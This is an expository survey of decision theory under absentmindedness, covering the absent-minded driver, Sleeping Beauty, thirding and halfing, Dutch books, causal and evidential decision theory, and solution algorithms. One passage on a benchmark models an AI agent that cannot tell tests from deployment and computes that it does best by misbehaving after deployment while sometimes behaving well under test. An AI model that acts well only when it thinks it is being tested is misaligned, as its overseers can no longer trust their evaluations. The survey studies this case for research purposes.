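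In some versions of the experiment, participants' choices were better than their plans. With payoffs of 30, 50 and 10, the best plan is to continue 25% of the time. Participants planned to continue between 37% and 45% of the time, but when acting they did so between 28% and 31% of the time. Someone who used the acting figure at both exits would earn more, on average, than someone who kept to the planned one. In the version with payoffs of 20, 50 and 30, the change between planning and acting was in the wrong direction and would reduce earnings. Inconsistency between planning and acting is therefore a poor measure of how well people chose.

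No pattern of behavior could settle the argument about control. Aumann and colleagues make a claim about what a driver has reason to do, and it would hold even if every driver exited too often. Their account predicts little about a driver who has found the best plan, since he is then indifferent between exiting and continuing. If everyone had stuck to their plans, that would not have refuted Piccione and Rubinstein either, since people may keep to a plan out of habit.

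The experiments bear on how people should prepare for forgetting. Levati and colleagues mention that two of their mothers take daily pills for blood pressure and often can't remember whether they have taken that day's. If people in this position tend to depart from their plans, a good plan isn't enough, and it helps to arrange things in advance so that the later choice doesn't depend on a guess. A pillbox with a compartment for each day does this, as coloring the exits would for the absent-minded driver.

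## What the driver should believe about where he is

If a driver continues with probability 2/3, three out of every five visits he makes to an exit are to the first one, so the calculations so far have put his confidence that he is there at 3/5. This follows from one rule for self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is, rather than about which course of events is real. Another rule gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein state both rules and adopt the first, but say that they "do not have a firm view" about which is right.

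### Counting visits and counting trips

Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, so that p = 1/2. In 100 trips he reaches the first exit about 100 times and the second about 50 times. The rule that Piccione and Rubinstein call consistency counts visits. Since 100 of the 150 visits are to the first exit, his credence that he is there should be 2/3. If P(h) is the probability that the agent's strategy leads to a point h, then at an information set X

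credence in h = P(h) ÷ (the sum of P(h′) over all points h′ in X).

For the driver, the credence in the first exit is 1/(1 + p).

Without absentmindedness, this rule is the ordinary formula for conditional probability. With absentmindedness, one trip can add to the sum more than once, so the sum is 3/2 even though the driver reaches an exit with probability 1. Tewolde and colleagues call this sum the visit frequency, to distinguish it from the probability of reaching X at all, and call the rule generalized thirding.

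The other rule, which Piccione and Rubinstein call Z-consistency, counts trips. Half of the trips end at the first exit, and all of their credence goes there. The other half pass both exits, so each exit gets half of their credence. The driver's credence in the first exit is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In general, if n(z) is the number of times a course of events z passes through X, then

credence in h = (the sum of P(z)/n(z) over every z through h) ÷ (the sum of P(z) over every z through X).

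For the driver this comes to 1 − p/2. Philosophers call this approach halfing and the first one thirding, after the answers the two approaches give in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

The two rules agree whenever every trip has the same number of visits. Under either rule, a driver who always exits is certain that he is at the first exit, and one who always continues gives that probability 1/2. Changing rules doesn't remove the conflict that Piccione and Rubinstein found between planning and acting. In their calculation, a driver who planned p = 2/3 and can now choose a new p for the rest of the trip switches to 1/3. If we use the halfer's credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit, he still switches, but to 5/12.

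### Sleeping Beauty

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, asked the same question about someone whose actions make no difference. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. A drug makes her forget each waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

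Elga traces the name "Sleeping Beauty" to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and notes that the problem already appears as an example in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. A driver who tosses a fair coin at the first exit is in almost the same position as Beauty. He visits one exit if the toss leads him to exit and two if it leads him to continue. But the driver chose how likely he was to continue, whereas nothing Beauty does affects how often she wakes.

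| Beauty's credence | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, if she then learns that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The main argument for 1/2 is that Beauty has learned nothing relevant. Her credence in heads was 1/2 before she fell asleep, and she already knew she would wake at least once. The simplest argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

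Elga's own argument for 1/3 has two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, because the two wakings feel exactly alike. The two tails possibilities therefore deserve equal credence. The researchers don't need the result until Tuesday, so it should make no difference if they toss the coin after the Monday waking. In that case, if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would know that nobody had tossed the fair coin yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. The two Monday possibilities therefore deserve equal credence too, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3.

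Halfers who follow David Lewis reject the second step. They accept that Beauty should conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday, so they have to say she should then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads on its next toss. Double halfers keep her credence at 1/2 throughout, but they have to give up conditionalization for evidence about what day it is. Thirders have to explain why her credence drops to 1/3 when she wakes. Elga's answer is that the time had no bearing on the coin on Sunday but does when she wakes, because the coin must have landed tails if today is Tuesday. He accepts that this conflicts with Reflection, since Beauty knows on Sunday what her credence will be on Monday.

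Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026), which adds a new argument for that view. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands, and can reason while she dreams. Since the dreams don't depend on the coin, her credence in heads during a dream is still 1/2. She can't tell which morning it is, so she should give some credence to its being Tuesday after heads. When the researchers wake her, she can rule this out, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she had divided her credence equally among the four combinations of day and result, her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

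A halfer could answer that a Beauty who reasons in her dreams is in a different situation from the Beauty of the original story. Ackermans replies that nothing in the original story rules out dreams, and that philosophers routinely apply the same norms of belief to agents that are never awake, such as teams of scientists. But a halfer can still hold that the dream matters. If the coin lands heads, the dream gives Beauty a moment on Tuesday when she wonders what day it is, and without the dream there is no such moment to rule out.

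### Betting against a halfer

Piccione and Rubinstein show how halfing can cost an agent money. A fair coin determines whether the agent visits an information set once or twice. At every visit, someone offers it a deal that pays $1.10 if this is its only visit and loses it $1 otherwise. A halfer is 1/2 confident that this is its only visit, so it expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 5 cents and accepts. But it accepts at every visit, so it ends up either $1.10 ahead or $2 behind with equal probability, an average loss of 45 cents. A thirder is only 1/3 confident that this is its only visit, so it expects to lose 30 cents on each deal and refuses.

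Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump,'" although the halfer still comes out ahead half the time. One more bet, offered before the toss, makes the loss certain. The agent receives $1.60 if there are two visits and pays $1.50 if there is only one. This is also worth an expected 5 cents, so the agent accepts. If there is one visit, it gains $1.10 and pays $1.50, and if there are two, it loses $2 and gains $1.60, so it loses 40 cents either way. Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Conitzer (2015) points out in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that it works against halfers who use causal decision theory.

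The deals at each visit depend on the same assumption. The halfer accepts because it counts only what accepting now would cause. A halfer who uses evidential decision theory treats accepting now as a sign that it also accepts at the other visit, if there is one, so it expects to lose 45 cents (0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.45) and refuses.

Halfing can also lead an agent to turn down a good bet. Aumann and colleagues' forgetful passenger does best by buying his $30 ticket at every intersection, but a halfer keeps a credence of 1/4 that the car will pass both intersections, so he values the ticket at $25 and never buys it.

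Aumann and colleagues use the ticket to work out what the passenger should believe. If he buys at every intersection, on average he buys 1.5 tickets and wins $50, so he breaks even at $33.33 a ticket. That price is fair at an intersection only if his credence there that the car will pass both is 1/3, which is the thirder's credence.

These arguments assume that an agent should maximize the expected value of its bets. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, calls this assumption a mistake and instead has Beauty choose the bets that are best in the long run. The best betting strategy is then the same whether she chooses it before the experiment or on waking. Abramowitz finds that a series of bets can still guarantee a loss for her if she is a halfer, but not if she is a thirder.

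How much money a belief earns is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Conitzer describes a game in which Beauty is certain to wake three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she assumes that she presses the same button on both other days. Pressing Right today then gains her $100, whichever button that is. A causal decision theorist will therefore press Right every day and end up with $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left, even though nobody disputes that her credence should be 1/3 for each day.

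Now suppose a coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. She plays this game if it lands heads, and one that pays $100 for each Left if it lands tails. If she mistakenly thought heads had only a 1% chance, she would press Left every day and earn more on average than someone with the correct belief.

The bets against halfers don't have this flaw, because the agent's gain or loss on each bet doesn't depend on whether it accepts the others. So they are better evidence than the button game. But using them as evidence still means judging a belief by how well it serves a plan made before the experiment. As Conitzer says, a halfer can answer that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, even if she would have planned something else.

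### Why reaching an exit changes the value of the trip

Halfers have an advantage when we ask what the whole trip is worth. The driver's rise in value from 4/3 at the bar to 8/5 at an exit depends on thirding, and it comes from how often each kind of trip passes an exit:

| Trip ends at | Payoff | Probability at the bar | Exits visited | Thirder's credence at an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous area | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/5 |
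| Home | 4 | 2/9 | 2 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 1 | 4/9 | 2 | 8/15 |

The driver reaches both exits in each of the two better outcomes, so a thirder gives those outcomes twice the weight he gave them at the bar. A halfer at an exit keeps the probabilities he had at the bar, so he still values the trip at 4/3.

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, conclude that the value of such a game to someone in the middle of it is not well defined without further assumptions. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe Grove and Halpern's setup, each possibility is a pair, a complete trip and an exit on it, and there are two natural ways to assign probabilities to the pairs. The way that matches halfing keeps the value of the trip constant, while the way that matches thirding changes it. Grove and Halpern argue that some reasonable assumptions remove the conflict between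 planning and acting, and that the assumptions that would justify Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations also make the result seem less like a paradox.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, goes further and blames the paradox on thirding. He argues that a halfer has to adjust his credence about what he will do at the first exit, as well as his credence about which exit he is at. With p = 2/3, a halfer is 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit. He is also 1/3 confident that he will end up in the dangerous area, which he can reach only from the first exit. So if he learned that he was at the first exit, he would have to be 1/2 confident that he was about to leave the highway there. If we make this adjustment and assume that he chooses the same p at every exit, his expected value on the road is 4p − 3p². This is the formula he used at the bar, so p = 2/3 is again the best choice.

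The adjustment has the same drawback as Lewis's answer about Monday. The driver knows that his randomizing device has a 1/3 chance of coming up "exit", and he hasn't used it yet. But if he learned that he was at the first exit, he would be 1/2 confident that it will come up "exit". A thirder would be 1/3 confident, matching the known chance, but has to accept that the trip's expected value rises when he reaches an exit.

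Which of these is worse depends partly on what the driver uses the value for. Suppose somebody offers him 1.5 at every exit to give up the trip. A thirder who always refuses values the trip at 8/5, so he refuses again. A halfer values it at 4/3 and accepts. Accepting is the better policy, because it guarantees him 1.5 at the first exit, while always refusing is worth 4/3. The earlier bets favored thirding because the agent won or lost money at every visit, but a driver can sell his trip only once. Thirding doesn't force him to refuse, though, because a thirder who always accepts knows that any exit he reaches is the first and has no reason to start refusing.

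Halfers can't claim that credences never change in this way when nothing surprising happens. Aumann and colleagues give an example without absentmindedness in which a passenger's credence in reaching a destination is 1/3 at the start and 1/2 at each of two later information sets. The same numbers arise if a passenger is on one of three equally likely routes. The first passes a red sign, the second passes a blue sign, and the third passes both. He forgets each sign once it is behind him. Seeing red rules out the second route and seeing blue rules out the first, so either color raises his credence that he is on the third from 1/3 to 1/2. He was certain to see a sign and knew that either color would have this effect. Thirding and halfing agree here because no route passes the same sign twice.

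### When the agent's own choice determines where it is

Beauty can work out her credences before she decides anything, but the driver's credence about where he is depends on how often he exits, because both formulas for it contain p. He also needs that credence to decide how often to exit. Savage's requirement that states be independent of the agent's acts rules out this kind of circularity.

From the bar, reaching the first exit and reaching the second are also not mutually exclusive, because every trip that reaches the second has already reached the first. Their probabilities add up to 1 + p, so a driver who wants to know where he is cannot simply apply conditionalization to them.

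We can satisfy Savage's requirement by changing what the driver is uncertain about. Suppose that being absent-minded at an exit means driving past without noticing it. Before he sets out, the driver considers four states, according to where his attention will lapse:

| Attention lapses at | He plans to continue | He plans to exit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exit | 1 | 0 |
| First exit only | 1 | 4 |
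| Second exit only | 1 | 0 |
| Both exits | 1 | 1 |

His plan has no effect on which state is real. If he thinks there is a 30% chance of a lapse at the first exit only and a 10% chance of a lapse at both, planning to exit is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, and he should plan to exit. When he notices an exit, he can rule out a lapse at both. Exiting is then worth (0.3 ÷ 0.9) × 4, or about 1.33, still better than continuing. Noticing an exit can't change which plan is better, whatever the probabilities, because both plans yield 1 in the state he rules out.

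This model removes the conflict by changing the driver's problem from forgetting exits to missing them altogether. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver notices every exit and forgets it afterward. Rapsch stays closer to that original in his version of Gilboa's two agents. The agents are uncertain about random draws that neither agent's choice can influence, and his theorem confirms that continuing with probability 2/3 is best.

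Another model keeps the original story but includes the time in each state. The three possible trips and two moments (when the driver reaches the first exit and when he would reach the second) give six states. At the bar, he divides each trip's probability equally between its two moments. When he sees an exit, he rules out the state in which he has already turned off toward the dangerous area. The states exclude one another, so he can conditionalize in the ordinary way, and his credence that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), as thirding says. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention that one can derive their preferred rule from a set of possibilities that includes the time.

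Halfing results from updating on the same evidence by a different method, which Lewis described and called imaging. Imaging moves the probability of an excluded state to the most similar state that remains, which here is the earlier moment of the same trip. Every trip then keeps its original probability, and the driver's credence that he is at the first exit is 1 − p/2.

A case from Ackermans counts against updating in this way. You don't know which of the 30 days of June it is. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads you will die within seconds, unless it is June 1. You survive. If you conditionalize, you become 30/31 confident of tails. If you instead move all the excluded probability to "heads, and it is June 1", your confidence in tails stays at 1/2, which is absurd. A halfer can reply that your survival rules out whole courses of events, whereas seeing an exit rules out only one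 moment within a trip that is still possible.

If the driver conditionalizes on the six states and assumes that he will use the same p at every exit, his expected value at an exit is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This reaches its maximum of about 1.67 when p is about 0.53. Schwarz gets the same figure for a thirder who uses evidential decision theory. On this view, the driver should choose 2/3 if he has to fix his strategy at the bar and 0.53 if he decides on the road. The two answers would not conflict, because on the road he has learned that he hasn't turned off yet.

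But following this advice lowers the driver's expected payoff, as calculated at the bar, from 1.33 at p = 2/3 to about 1.28 at p = 0.53. The formula counts a trip's payoff once for every exit the driver visits, then divides by the average number of visits. It therefore gives the average payoff per visit, but the driver receives the payoff only once per trip. Adding the time to the states doesn't satisfy Savage's requirement either, because the driver's choice of p still affects how probable each of the six states is. He therefore has to settle his beliefs and his strategy together.

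## Which rule of belief fits which rule of choice

A halfer who uses causal decision theory accepts the losing deal offered at every visit, while a halfer with the same credences who uses evidential decision theory refuses it. So when an agent loses money or abandons a good plan, we can't blame its rule of belief until we know which decision theory it uses.

### Four answers for the driver

Schwarz works out what the absent-minded driver should do on the road under each combination, with the usual payoffs of 0 at the first exit, 4 at the second and 1 at the motel:

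| | Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Continue with probability 0.53 | Continue with probability 2/3 |
| Halfing | Continue with probability 2/3 | No stable choice |

An evidential decision theorist treats the p he chooses now as evidence of the p he uses at every exit. This gives the two earlier formulas, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) for a thirder and 4p − 3p² for a halfer.

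Piccione and Rubinstein's 4/9 is not in the table. They let the driver choose for later exits too, but hold fixed his credence about where he is. Schwarz considers holding it fixed a mistake, because on the evidential view a lower p is also a sign that the driver is at the first exit.

A causal decision theorist holds fixed what he does at the other exit, so a causal thirder gets 2/3, as Aumann and colleagues did. Schwarz finds this answer unsatisfying. A driver who is certain he uses 2/3 expects 8/5 whatever he does now, so he has no reason to prefer 2/3 to any other probability. He knows he would be equally indifferent at the other exit, so it is hard to see how he can be certain he uses 2/3.

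The causal halfer is worse off. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3, so his credence that he is at the first exit is also 2/3. Exiting now is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, and continuing now is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. Randomizing as planned is worth only 4/3, because his credence that the device will come up "continue", given that he is at the first exit, is only 1/2. He would rather continue without randomizing. But once he plans always to continue, he is in the same cycle as the driver without a coin.

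Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, compares this with a story in which Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for you there. Whichever city you choose, you will wish you had chosen the other. Letting a fair coin decide solves the problem, as long as Death can't predict the toss. Randomizing does not help the causal halfer, because whatever p he expects to use, his best choice is 0 or 1. Exiting and continuing tie when he expects p to be about 0.74, but each is then worth about 1.49 and randomizing only about 1.32.

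The driver is certain that he makes the same choice at every exit, so Schwarz tentatively suggests that even a causal decision theorist should ignore possibilities in which he doesn't. The causal halfer would then choose 2/3. But by the same reasoning a causal thirder would choose 0.53, so the suggestion removes the difference between the two decision theories in this problem.

### Why two of the combinations work

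The two combinations that lead to 2/3 also lead to the same decisions about bets. A causal thirder expects to lose 30 cents by accepting the losing deal, and an evidential halfer expects to lose 45 cents. The second loss is larger by a factor of 1.5, the average number of visits.

More generally, suppose a course of events W has prior probability P(W) and contains N(W) visits, and a bet gains X(W) at each of them. A thirder multiplies the probability of W by N(W), because thirding counts visits. An evidential decision theorist multiplies the gain by N(W), because accepting once is a sign of accepting every time. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer each multiply by N(W) once, so both accept the bet when

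the sum of P(W) × N(W) × X(W) over all W is greater than 0.

This sum is what the agent, at the planning stage, would expect to gain from accepting the bet at every visit. Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that Briggs used this equivalence to prove that neither agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

A causal halfer never multiplies by N(W), and an evidential thirder does so twice. Briggs showed that the evidential thirder can also face a sure loss. Before the coin toss, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, someone offers her a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder values it at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × (5 + 5) = 0, so she accepts if the winnings are a cent higher. After heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and after tails she loses $15 and wins $10,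 so she loses about $5 either way.

Halfers can use this to defend themselves. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) answers Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues instead that a halfer can be vulnerable to a Dutch book without being irrational. Causal decision theorists may accept this more readily than others, because they already think a rational agent will take both of Newcomb's boxes and predictably end up poorer.

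### From bets to whole plans

Tewolde and colleagues report that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the result from bets to strategies. A strategy is a solution for a combination of a rule of belief and a rule of choice if an agent that follows it never has reason, by that combination's standards, to change what it does at an information set it reaches while keeping its behavior at all others fixed. The best plan is always a solution for evidential theory with generalized double halving, and every solution for that combination is also a solution for causal theory with generalized thirding.

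Generalized thirding counts visits, and generalized double halving counts trips. Generalized double halving keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, because she wakes on Monday whichever way the coin lands.

To see why the best plan is a solution for the evidential combination, suppose the agent is at an information set X and considers a different lottery over its actions there. What it does at X can't affect whether it reaches X in the first place, and it makes no difference to courses of events that miss X. The value of the plan at the planning stage is

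(probability of reaching X) × (value of the plan at X) + (contribution of the courses of events that miss X).

Only the value at X changes with the lottery, so a lottery that looks better at X would have made a better plan. This is impossible if the plan was already the best.

For the causal combination, we need to look at small changes. The driver's advantage from continuing rather than exiting was the slope of the planning curve divided by the average number of exits he reaches.

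The same relationship holds in every problem of this kind. If a causal thirder preferred some action to one that the plan uses, the agent could have improved the plan by shifting a little probability from the worse action to the better one. An evidential agent that rejects every change of lottery also rejects these small shifts, so its solutions are also solutions for the causal thirder.

### A Dutch book in colored rooms

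Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer constructs a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders, for a case where her information differs between awakenings.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday's waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The four possible sequences of rooms are equally likely:

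| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's ticket | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's ticket | (no offer) | +9 | +9 | (no offer) |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Beauty buys the first ticket because she expects to gain 1. If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, grey". Each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that she should have a credence of 1/3 in each. A causal decision theorist values the ticket at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys in a white room, she also buys in a black one. She therefore expects to gain 18 if the sequence has both a white and a black room, and values buying at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She buys, and the same reasoning leads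 her to buy in a black room.

When she wakes in a white room, she mistakenly counts what she would gain in a black room in the two sequences that contain both colors, but not the 24 she would lose in a black room in the sequence that the white walls have ruled out. Before the experiment, she would have expected to lose 3 by planning to buy the later tickets. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, halfing cancels the extra weight that evidential theory gives to repeated choices. It can't do that here, because no sequence contains two wakings that she can't tell apart.

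Beauty can avoid the loss by treating her choice as evidence only about what she does when she has exactly the same information. Tewolde and colleagues build this restriction into their definition of evidential theory, and the guarantee for the best plan depends on it. Conitzer finds the restriction hard to justify. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Beauty might even learn from a brain examination that the color of a room doesn't influence her decisions. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in a room of the other color.

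The same loss can occur without forgetting. In another version, two women with the same psychology share a bank account, and one wakes in the white room and the other in the black. Each treats her own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and together they lose 2. Conitzer concludes that the argument counts heavily against evidential decision theory, though it may not apply to cases like Newcomb's, where an act is evidence about something other than similar decisions. An agent that chooses one policy for both colors before the experiment also avoids the loss, because it can see in advance that buying the later tickets costs 3 on average.

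### Solutions that fall short of the best plan

The best plan is guaranteed to be among the solutions, but there may be others. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, each standard has a different set of solutions. An agent comes to a junction and chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it comes to a second junction that it can't tell from the first. Choosing R at either junction leads to a gate, where the agent chooses X or Y without remembering how it got there. It gets 5 for choosing L, then R, then X, 1 for choosing R, then Y, and 0 for any other route.

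| Plan | Expected value | Solution for evidential halfing? | Solution for causal thirding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C (and X if it ever reaches the gate) | 0 | No | Yes |

An agent that plans to choose C gains nothing by choosing L just this once, because it will then choose C at the next junction. Choosing R this once also yields 0, because it will then choose X at the gate. A causal thirder therefore keeps to C. An evidential halfer rejects C, since randomizing equally between L and R at both junctions would be worth 5/4. But it can still get stuck on the plan of choosing R and then Y, because switching to the best plan requires changing its behavior at the junctions and the gate together.

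The same difference appears in the case of the driver with the guest house. A causal thirder may settle for always exiting, which has a payoff of 1. An evidential halfer doesn't, because he has only one information set and his choice there determines the whole plan. In this and every other problem with one information set, his solutions are exactly the best plans.

With more information sets, neither combination limits how bad a solution can be. The password user can get stuck on entering L twice under either one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that, in a problem with this structure, we can raise the reward for entering R twice without limit and still give the agent no reason to switch.

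### Three kinds of optimum

In the junction problem, if each action's letter stands for its probability, a strategy's expected value is the polynomial 5LRX + RY. We can picture this polynomial as a landscape in which each strategy is a location and its expected value is the height.

The best plan has the highest expected payoff of all plans. A plan is a solution for evidential halfing if the agent can't raise its expected payoff by changing its action probabilities at just one information set, however large the change. We can think of the agent as a team with one member for each information set, all with the same payoffs. At a solution, no member can improve the result alone.

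A solution for causal thirding is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where the plan's value has no upward slope in any direction the agent can move. A KKT point need not be a maximum. If the agent at C moves a small probability d from C to L and R, half to each, the plan's value rises from 0 to 5d²/4. For d = 0.01 this is only 0.000125, and the slope at C itself is zero. A KKT point can even be a minimum, such as the guest-house plan of continuing with probability 1/4, which is the worst plan available.

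### How hard the solutions are to find

Weaker standards make solutions easier to compute. The following table gives the difficulty for a single agent. High precision means the permitted error can shrink exponentially as the problem grows, and moderate precision means it shrinks only polynomially.

| Goal | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any plan reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
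| Find a solution for evidential halfing | PLS-complete (with a fixed limit on the actions at each information set) | Polynomial time (with the same limit) |
| Find a solution for causal thirding | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS contains problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly improving a solution until no improvement is left, although this may take an extremely long time. CLS contains the corresponding problems for moving uphill on a continuous surface. Theorists believe CLS is a smaller class than PLS. Finding a causal solution can't be NP-hard unless another widely held conjecture is false.

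Finding the best plan is NP-hard even without absentmindedness. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that with absentmindedness, approximating the best value is also hard, even for trees with only three moves and one information set. Finding an exact answer adds another difficulty, because the best plans for some simple problems have irrational probabilities.

Causal solutions are also easier to check. A causal thirder's expected value for a lottery over actions is an average of its expected values for the individual actions, so testing each action is enough. An evidential halfer has to consider every possible lottery, because a lottery can be better than any of the actions in it. If there is no limit on the number of actions, an evidential halfer cannot efficiently achieve even moderate precision, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

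Tewolde and colleagues (2024) ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal reasoning takes less computation because it accepts more strategies as solutions, including bad ones. This helps little if the agent wants a good solution, because deciding whether either combination has a solution whose value exceeds a given threshold is again NP-hard.

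### Searching in practice

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tests algorithms on 61 problems of three kinds. In one kind, a tester runs an AI agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell simulation from reality or remember earlier tests. In another, the agent searches a network for suitable candidates but has to forget every unsuitable one for privacy reasons. The rest are random decision trees.

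A small simulation problem shows what the algorithms are up against. Suppose the tester runs a test with probability 4/5, then a second with the same probability if the agent passes, and otherwise deploys the agent. After two passes, it always deploys. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0 and the process ends. An agent that behaves well with probability g can expect

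(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

The agent's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.43. Always misbehaving (g = 0) yields only 2, but it is also a solution for causal thirding. If the agent behaved well once, its expected payoff would fall to 1.8, because it would misbehave at the next opportunity. A hill-climbing algorithm that starts close to g = 0 will also stop at g = 0.

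The benchmark compares Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with methods that only look for KKT points. Gradient descent is used here to maximize, so it moves the strategy uphill in small steps. AMSGrad is a variant that adapts the step size. Regret matching keeps a running score for each action, which grows when the action would have done better than the current lottery. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive scores. RM+, a variant of regret matching, resets negative scores to zero.

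| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a four-hour limit. The comparison favored RM+'s competitors in one respect, because the experimenters reported the best of four step sizes for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad, while RM+ has no settings to tune. On a simulation problem with about 540,000 points, RM+ reached a value of 8.54 in 19 seconds and gradient descent reached it in 48 seconds. Gurobi had found only 6.41 when it hit its time limit.

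In the main comparison, the KKT methods reached the best plan in all six problems that Gurobi finished, but they don't always find it. On a random problem with about 42,000 points, Gurobi reached 0.69 without finishing, compared with 0.65 for RM+ and 0.55 for gradient descent. The paper also constructs a problem in which all the gradient and regret-matching methods stop at a solution that can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

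### Gains now and gains overall

An agent considering a change to its plan can measure the gain from that point on, or the amount the change adds to the plan's value at the planning stage. Suppose the password user remembers the first entry and plans to enter R first with probability 0.999 and L with probability 0.001, then R in either case. After entering L, the user would gain 1 by entering L again instead of R. At the planning stage, the same change adds only 0.001 to the plan's value.

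At any information set the agent can reach, the two measures differ only by a positive factor, so the same changes count as improvements under both. But a strategy can be close enough to a solution under only one of them. For example, if we ignore gains below 0.01, the user's plan passes under the planning-stage measure at the information set after L but fails under the other.

Tewolde and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that AI systems and teams should use the planning-stage measure because they should care about what a choice contributes to the overall result, whereas a person may care about how it affects their present self. The measure also avoids having to divide by how often the agent reaches the information set, as calculating gains from here on requires. That division magnifies small errors when visits are rare and is impossible when there are none. In their 2023 paper, they could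 place the causal problem in CLS only when a lower bound on these frequencies was easy to find.

The case for the other measure is that once an agent has reached a rare information set, it no longer matters how unlikely that was. The password user who has entered L loses a full unit by following the plan. The planning-stage measure also accepts any instruction, however foolish, at an information set that the plan never reaches. Halpern and Pass try to keep the advantages of both views. Their players commit to strategies before the game starts, but the strategies must also be optimal at points that the players don't expect to reach.

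Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, defend judging each action at the point where the agent takes it, because it is often hard to make sense of a forgetful agent controlling its later actions. They prove that solutions of this kind exist in every finite game with any number of players, whereas ordinary equilibria in behavioral strategies sometimes do not. In their example, a policeman waits for an absent-minded driver either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera always catches her at the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if not. For any fixed behavior by the policeman, she does better by always exiting or always continuing than by randomizing, but he can anticipate either, so no ordinary equilibrium exists.

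If each player controls only the present action, there is a solution in which she continues with probability 0.62, the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45, and she escapes 38% of the time. With his behavior fixed, she would escape 55% of the time by always exiting, so this solution makes sense only if she can't choose for both exits at once. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach suits some problems better than others. In the password game, for example, it does not rule out an implausible solution. They suggest that other concepts may be more suitable when an agent has more control over its later actions.

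## Misreading one's situation

A forgetful agent still knows which information set it is in, even if it can't tell which point in the set it has reached. An agent that misreads its situation may also be wrong or unsure about which information set it is in.

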